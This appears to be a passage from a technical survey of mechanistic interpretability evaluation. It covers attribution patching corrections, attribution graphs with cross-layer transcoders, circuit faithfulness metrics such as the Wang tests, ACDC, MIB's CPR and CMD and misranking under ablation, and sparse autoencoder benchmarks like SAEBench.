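| Llama-3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Here integrated gradients moves one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG. The one-step correction made Pythia's scores worse because the patches were too large for a local approximation. On factual recall, most of the error remained after each correction. The one-step correction also can't detect full saturation, because both the slope and the curvature are zero there, as in the example of min(a, 1) at a = 2.

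Without correction, attribution patching can underrate an important component. In GPT-2 small, it underestimated the effect of head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th instead of seventh. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score by dividing the second-order term by the first-order estimate, and they treat values above 0.3 as a warning. Head 4.11 scored 1.32. On Pythia-410m, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

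The correction needs one forward and two backward passes for each component, while exact patching needs one forward pass. By those counts, exact patching appears to take less compute and be more accurate for any single head. The reliability score uses the same second-order term, so it has the same compute problem.

In a follow-up with the same lead author, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) ran exact patches on 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2 9B. Some were a random sample spread over small and large attribution scores, and the rest were the neurons with the largest scores. They used the median error in the random sample to correct the score of every unmeasured neuron. The mean error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest scores. The sample has to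 be representative, since a correction based on the largest scores alone nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks.

Attribution errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on earlier prompts can be used to correct the scores on later ones. This correction reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B. Lower mean error did not always help to identify the ten most important components, so a study that uses attribution to select components should separately report how well it identifies the most important ones.

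### Older tests of input attributions

Many tests of attribution come from image classification, where the scores form a map of important pixels. In 2018, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced *deletion* and *insertion* curves. Deletion removes pixels in order of attributed importance and plots the probability of the predicted class. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

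The main objection to deletion tests is that they create unnatural inputs. An image with a third of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone. An attribution map whose top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image could then score better than one that correctly marks the object.

In ROAR (remove and retrain), published in 2019, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest from the training and test images, trained a new network, and measured how far accuracy fell. Many popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. However, ROAR measures the accuracy of the new network, while the rankings were computed for the original. The new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored, and if two regions carry the same information, removing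 one of them does not lower accuracy. In 2022, Rong and colleagues showed that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. ROAR needs new training runs for every method and each fraction of pixels removed, which makes it impractical for large language models.

Another reply is to replace the deleted part with something natural. Patching does this inside a network, though it can still combine activations that never occur together. MIB scores circuits with curves much like deletion curves, but it fills in activations from counterfactual prompts instead of grey pixels. Developers can also train a model from the start to cope with missing parts, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires in its definition of faithfulness. That removes the objection for new models but doesn't help with existing ones.

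Yeh and colleagues proposed two more tests in 2019. Let φ be the attribution map, expressed as predicted change per unit of input, and r a random change to the input x:

infidelity = average of (r · φ − (M(x) − M(x − r)))²

sensitivity = largest change in φ when x moves by at most a small set distance

Infidelity, like effect-size error, compares predicted with actual effects, but it squares the differences and averages them over many random changes. Its result depends on which changes the researcher chooses. Sensitivity tests whether an attribution map stays stable under small changes to the input, so a map that ignores the input gets a perfect score. Small numerical changes make less sense for text, which consists of separate tokens. Barez and colleagues instead suggest checking whether a component's measured effect stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased.

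The weight-randomisation check (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the attribution maps before and after. A map that barely changes can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method whose maps resemble outlines of the object, changed little when the later layers were randomised. The check is still a useful minimum, though a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites later work in which probes, circuit discovery and other methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

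### Attribution graphs

Even an accurate list of important edges doesn't show what information passes along them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses this by replacing a model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose parts are easier to interpret, then computing attributions between those parts.

The substitute is a *cross-layer transcoder*. It contains millions of units, here called *latents*, of which only about a hundred are active at any token. A latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one:

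latent activations at layer k = f(encoder matrix × residual stream at layer k)

reconstructed MLP output at layer n = sum over k ≤ n of (decoder matrix from k to n × latent activations at layer k)

The function f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. Researchers then label a latent by reading texts on which it is active. The attention heads do not change.

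The reconstruction is imperfect. When 10 million latents replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position. Each addition is an *error node*, which influences other nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

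With those values fixed, one latent's direct influence on another is linear:

edge weight = activation of the source × gradient of the target's input with respect to the source

This is the same kind of formula as in attribution patching, but here the first-order approximation introduces no error. Errors can instead come from differences between the replacement model and the original.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and then to latents that promote the answer "Austin". They tested this path in the original model by suppressing the Texas latents and activating latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

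### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents and how much of unexplained error. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines *replacement* as the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through latents alone. It defines *completeness* as the share of nodes' incoming edges that come from latents or input tokens instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

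Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from one latent and 0.2 from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is the average of the output's 0.8 and the latent's 0.5, with weights of 1 and 0.8, which gives 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to a path that starts at an error node.

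In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Full graphs are too large to read, so most readers see a pruned one. On another prompt, the default pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

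The scores are comparable across studies only if the studies count the same things. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, uses versions of the scores that credit only the latents a user has grouped together. Grouping more latents can therefore raise a graph's scores even when the graph itself hasn't changed.

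### Testing graphs against the original model

Since both scores describe only the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated latents in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement is guaranteed because the experiments held attention fixed and set MLP outputs to preset values over the first few layers, where direct effects must match the graph. Effects that pass through several latents are a harder test of the graph's accuracy.

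Comparing how the two models respond to the same disturbance gave less favourable results. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and the changes diverged more in size than in direction. The graphs are therefore better evidence of which latents affect each other than of how strongly they do so.

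Fixing the attention weights also leaves out how the model decides where to attend. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer mainly to a latent that responds to text following "(b)" and was active on the correct answer. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. This gap lowers neither score, because information carried by fixed attention does not count as error. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

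Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and several groups have since extended it. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to an image generator. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image classifiers stayed close to their original performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but performed worse when transcoders replaced every layer at all positions.

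A replacement model can match the original's outputs very closely on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on the most likely next token for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that poor reconstruction can't explain why it found no circuit for extracting information at that size. High agreement makes poor reconstruction a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a transcoder can reproduce an output by a different mechanism. The 98.7% can't be compared with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues report, because they deliberately chose prompts on which the original model was unsure.

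## Scoring circuits

To test a candidate circuit, such as one made of the connections with the highest attribution scores, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit alone still produces the behaviour. The circuit's score depends heavily on how they do both steps, and a worse circuit sometimes scores higher than a better one.

### The three tests of Wang and colleagues

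Wang and colleagues set three tests for the 26 heads in their Mary-and-John circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when circuit C is active and every other attention head is mean-ablated, and let F(M) be the average for the full model, which is 3.56. *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform as well as the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

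A small gap doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough. Each has a gap of zero on its own, although the model uses both. The Wang completeness test detects the omission, because it requires this difference to be small for every set K of the circuit's heads:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

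If C is one of the two sub-circuits and K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still has the other sub-circuit, so the incompleteness is large.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a few. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as the Name Mover Heads, gave small incompleteness values. A greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize incompleteness, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is not complete by this standard. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

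*Minimality* checks for heads that the circuit doesn't need:

minimality of head v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For each head, this value must be high for at least one K. The choice of K matters because a backup head may have no effect until the heads it backs up are removed. Every head in the circuit reached at least 1% of the model's logit difference, a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the Backup Name Mover Heads or the two heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it scored better than the full circuit on faithfulness. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness values for both circuits.

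### How each test can mislead

Niels and Iván, participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme in winter 2023–24, built small examples in which the tests give odd results. In one, node A solves the task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. The model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel when both are present, but keeping only one makes the answer wrong.

| Circuit | Performance | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
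|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full model passes the minimality test because the test removes one node at a time, and removing either constant lowers performance from 1 to 0. Removing both changes nothing, so the full model would fail if a researcher had drawn the two constants as a single node. The circuit with A and +1 fails the completeness test even though its problem is a superfluous node. It fails because K can be the empty set, in which case incompleteness equals the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit can never count as complete.

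Faithfulness can mislead because it compares averages over prompts. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3 and the gap is zero, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

### ACDC and edge pruning

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Besides attribution, two kinds of automated search are common. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the whole model and works backwards from the output. For each connection, it replaces the signal with its value on a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection permanently if the KL divergence from the model's normal output rises by less than a set threshold. This avoids the linear approximation behind attribution, but as *CircuitKIT* notes, it needs one forward pass per connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,000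 connections at the level of heads and MLPs.

Edge pruning, introduced by Bhaskar and colleagues in 2024, gives every connection a trainable weight that controls how much of its normal signal is replaced. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to retain as few connections as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. At the end, each connection is either kept or removed.

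Both methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* trained a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours and applied it unchanged to seven new ones, where it found circuits of 480 to 1,175 connections. A separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

### What the ablation changes

The score of 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit is specific to one way of measuring it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the Mary-and-John circuit in several ways:

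- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When the ablation also respected the token positions named in the circuit, the median was well over 100%. This version comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, since they described their circuit as a set of connections.
- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
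- Averaging over a larger set of reference prompts raised the score.
- Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than dividing the average logit differences.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

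Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to show why no ablation is correct in general. The program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this signal unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study had tested three search methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods appeared to fail. When the reference circuit was also defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

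The choice of ablation thus partly defines the task. A Mary-and-John circuit must compute both that a name comes next and which name it is under zero ablation, but only which name it is when the ablation uses averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names.

More recent circuits show the same sensitivity. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored four Mary-and-John circuits in GPT-2 small by normalised recovery, where 1 means the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's. Learned constants are replacement values trained to disturb the output as little as possible.

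| Circuit | Size | Averages | Values from another prompt | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The edge-pruning circuits are the furthest from 1 when averages replace the missing activations and the closest to 1 when values from another prompt replace them. A study that reported only one column could therefore rank the methods differently depending on which column it chose.

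Keeping whole components can hide even larger errors. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a component if the search selected at least one of them, which restores connections the search had removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If the claim is about connections, the test should keep only the selected ones, as Miller and colleagues also recommend.

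### Several circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". It ran ACDC three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets (four frequency bands and one mixed set), which gave 75 circuits.

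Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences may not mean that the models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped on the others, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits.

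ACDC's one-at-a-time search helps explain this. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so slightly different prompts can change which one it keeps. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where ablations had already shown that the rules used different components. The experiments did not examine individual token positions or features inside components, so the models could still treat rare tokens differently at that level.

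*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searches for alternative circuits by penalising overlap with earlier ones, and argues that one task can have several distinct faithful circuits. A faithful circuit is therefore evidence that its components are sufficient for the behaviour under a given ablation, but not that they are the only way the model can produce it.

Comparing circuits from two models requires further choices, such as how to break ties between scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple formal proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two circuits shared many of their ten top-ranked attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. A fixed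 rule for breaking ties can select the same heads in both models even when other heads have the same scores. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

Other claims were more robust. For example, the ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu extracted the most compact circuits again.

### The circuit track of MIB

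Mueller and colleagues designed the circuit track of MIB to compare search methods instead of single circuits. Their faithfulness score, f, is the normalised recovery with the fully ablated model as its baseline. They compute it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections, so that circuits made of heads and circuits made of connections have comparable sizes. Two areas summarise the resulting curve, with k as the share of connections kept:

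CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, the area under the curve

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, the area between the curve and 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for methods that find components that help the model give the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 if circuits of every size match the model. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include every connection gets a CMD of about 0.75, because the calculation uses a straight line from f = 0 at half the connections to f = 1 at all of them. Random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

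Circuits that are small enough to study hardly affect either area. Half of each area comes from circuits with more than half of the connections, and about 1% comes from circuits with at most 1% of the connections (roughly 320 in GPT-2 small). A method could fail completely on circuits this small and still have a CMD below 0.02.

In the original comparison, EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Plain EAP, a variant of EAP-IG that moves internal activations instead of the input embeddings, and a method that trains a mask over connections were competitive. Exact patching of every connection did best on the names task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.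 Methods that select whole components did poorly because each component adds many connections to the circuit.

The 2025 community competition also covered circuits. The table shows selected private test set results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small: CMD / CPR | Names, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
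| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Stable-sign selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of the three attribution methods with those of edge pruning. Stable-sign selection drops connections whose score is positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, then optimises which of the rest to keep. It had strong CMD scores overall but did worse than plain EAP on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with 0.45 against 0.09. The names task leaves little room to measure progress, with differences of 0.01 between methods. The harder science questions leave more, as the best listed CMD for Llama-3.1 is 0.18.

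The two scores in a cell cannot come from the same circuits. For any one series of circuits, CPR differs from 1 by at most CMD, but EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small. This is probably because the CPR circuits contain only the connections with the highest positive scores, while the CMD circuits also contain those that work strongly against the right answer. For the same method, model and task, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03, which could come from a single series. Its CPR values are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

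A high CPR can also mean that circuits overshoot the full model's score. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), the method MAttr had a higher CPR than the new method JuntaLearner, mostly because of overshoot. Over twelve model-task combinations, the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. CMD is the better measure for a claim about how the model works, because the components that lower the model's score are part of the model too.

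*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding opposing components, since including them lowers f. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may contain opposing components without the ones they oppose. But leaving opposing components out of circuits of every size would push f above 1.

CMD also has more than one definition. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) expands it as "circuit-model difference" but uses it for the same area. Wu and Barez define it using the model's score on the corrupted prompt as the baseline, instead of the fully ablated model's score. The two baselines are equal if the ablation replaces every activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, but can differ if it uses averages.

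### Errors that circuits fail to reproduce

An account of how a model works should also cover its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared each circuit's answers with the model's, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. With averages as the replacement, the four Mary-and-John circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right. On the prompts it got wrong, the circuit found by hand gave the same wrong answer 15.2% of the time, despite its recovery of 0.956. The figure was 11.8% for ACDC, 11.4% for edge pruning and 41.7% for EAP-IG, whose circuit had far more connections. Guessing would have matched half of the model's errors, because only two names were possible answers, so the circuits mostly gave the right answer where the model was wrong.

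Zhang and colleagues considered whether the errors had margins so small that any slight disturbance would flip them. When they compared right and wrong answers with equally small margins, the difference shrank on some multiple-choice tasks but persisted for every Mary-and-John circuit. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

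Restoring omitted heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit found by hand and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model on these errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains reasonably well how GPT-2 small gets the name right, but it leaves out much of what makes the model choose the wrong one.

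### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which requires only that the better circuit get the better score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether it does, using pairs of circuits of equal size so that neither gains an advantage by keeping more of the model.

Each circuit gets two scores. Validation faithfulness is the negative KL divergence between the model's outputs and the circuit's on 100 prompts. Held-out agreement is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, even if that answer is wrong. For this score, values from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. On the Greater-Than task, which asks for a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18", the held-out score is instead the share of valid answers. A pair of circuits is *misranked*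 if the circuit with the lower held-out score has the higher faithfulness.

The first experiment used no search method. It took published circuits for four tasks and the known circuits of ten small transformers, then replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. With resampling in both scores, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four published tasks. On Greater-Than, replacing resampling with zero ablation in the faithfulness score raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, about the same as chance, and the preferred circuit in misranked pairs was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. On the names task, however, zero ablation misranked fewer pairs than mean ablation (19.5% compared with 24.7%).

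The second experiment compared circuits from four search methods, each run with 30 random seeds. Edge-SP trains a mask over connections, much like edge pruning. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four published tasks, with the average loss in the held-out score in brackets.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
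| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, faithfulness ranks circuits much better than chance, and most of its mistakes are small because circuits from the same method tend to perform similarly. Some of these near-ties may be due to the small number of prompts. In the larger pool of edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involve a performance gap of at least 5 points, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 under zero ablation.

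Changing the metric does not prevent misranking. On the same tasks, the misranking rate under resampling was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. All three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations, so agreement between them is not a reliable safeguard against misranking.

The paper attributes many of these failures to *context distortion*. Ablation leaves the circuit's components in place but changes the signals they receive from the rest of the model. A head that normally uses a signal from outside the circuit to decide where to attend may attend elsewhere when that signal comes from another prompt. One circuit may score higher than another because the replaced signals disrupt it less, even if it is no closer to what the intact model does.

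To test this explanation, the study selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and lost at least 0.5 points. It then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, in the same places for both circuits, and recomputed faithfulness. For each pair, it tried up to 50 random sets of connections on the validation prompts and rechecked those that reversed the ranking on the held-out prompts. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set reversed the ranking on both, including 49 of the 50 cases that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, where a group is all the excluded inputs to one component.

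These reversals show that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. They do not show that restoration is a better score, because a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. Because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, interpreting the 96% also requires knowing how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

The held-out score is also limited because it depends on an intervention. It measures how closely a circuit matches the model's answers under resampling, so the higher error rates for mean and zero ablation partly reflect how much their results differ from those of resampling. Only the resampling column uses the same intervention for both scores. A circuit can also match the model's answers through a different mechanism from the one the model uses. Isolating a circuit without changing the conditions in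 which it works is still an open problem.

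## Scoring sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to split a model's activations into latents, similar to those of a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent has a direction in activation space and an activation value on each input, which is usually zero. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters.

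Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers score SAEs with indirect tests. Several of these tests are noisy, and some can give higher scores to worse SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of latent activations h, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from them:

h = ReLU(encoder matrix × x + encoder bias)

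rebuilt x = decoder matrix × h + decoder bias

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one latent, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. Training minimises

loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × sum of h

The constant λ sets the balance between the reconstruction error and the penalty on active latents.

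Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, such as its first 128 latents and its first 512, and is trained on the sum of their losses. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents, so general concepts tend to end up in the earliest ones.

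### Sparsity against reconstruction

Most studies report three basic metrics:

L0 = average number of latents active at once

explained variance = 1 − average of |x − rebuilt x|² / average of |x − mean of x|²

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − SAE loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

The losses in the last formula measure the language model's error in predicting the next token when x is intact, replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, or replaced by zeros. Zeroing a whole layer ruins the model's predictions, so the denominator is large and the score can look better than it should. If the original loss is 2.0, the zeroed loss 12.0 and the SAE loss 2.5, the loss recovered is 9.5/10 = 0.95, even though the model's loss has risen by 25%.

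Reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active, so comparing two SAEs on reconstruction is fair only at a similar L0. Researchers usually aim for an L0 between 20 and 200. But even an SAE that does well on both sparsity and reconstruction may be useless. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* (2025) that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 by using a separate latent for every possible activation, which would explain nothing.

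The sparsity penalty can also make latents less interpretable. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about pigs activates both. An SAE with one latent for each concept incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "pig" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation by itself with a value of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The "mammal" latent is then active on every mammal except pigs. This is called *feature absorption*, and it can mislead anyone who labels the latent "mammal" after reading a sample of texts about other mammals.

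### The SAEBench tests

Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench, a set of eight metrics, to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One metric is loss recovered. Another tests *unlearning* by suppressing latents linked to dangerous biology and checking that the model keeps its other knowledge. The other six work as follows.

*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as the language of a text. The test averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a logistic regression probe on them. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, usually with k = 1, 2 or 5. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later addition to SAEBench, *sae-probes*, has 113 datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

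*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training data might be biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can rely on gender to predict profession. The test finds the N latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and measures the probe's accuracy on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (unbiased probe's accuracy − biased accuracy)

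If the biased probe scores 0.70, an unbiased one 0.95, and the biased one 0.80 after the ablation, SCR is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. For each class, the test zeroes the N latents that matter most to its probe:

TPP = drop in that probe's accuracy − average drop in the other probes' accuracy

A high score means that the SAE represents each class with its own small set of latents.

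*RAVEL* tests whether latents can change one fact without changing others. The model reads a prompt about Paris, and a trained mask selects which latent activations at "Paris" to replace with those from "Tokyo". If the mask targets the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The *cause* score measures how often the targeted attribute changes, the *isolation* score measures how often the others stay the same, and the *disentanglement* score is their average. A supervised method that learns its own directions reaches 0.87, which is a realistic upper reference point for SAEs.

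The *absorption* test uses the first letters of words. A supervised probe finds the direction for, say, "starts with S", and sparse probing finds the main latent or latents for the same property. Each latent's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the probe's direction. When the probe is right but the main latents contribute less than the full activation does, the score is

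absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the main latent contributes 1 on the word "snake" and a latent for snakes contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. With the default settings, any latent besides the main one counts as absorbing if its contribution is positive, so some of the score may come from directions that overlap by chance.

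For *automated interpretation*, one language model describes each latent in words and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.

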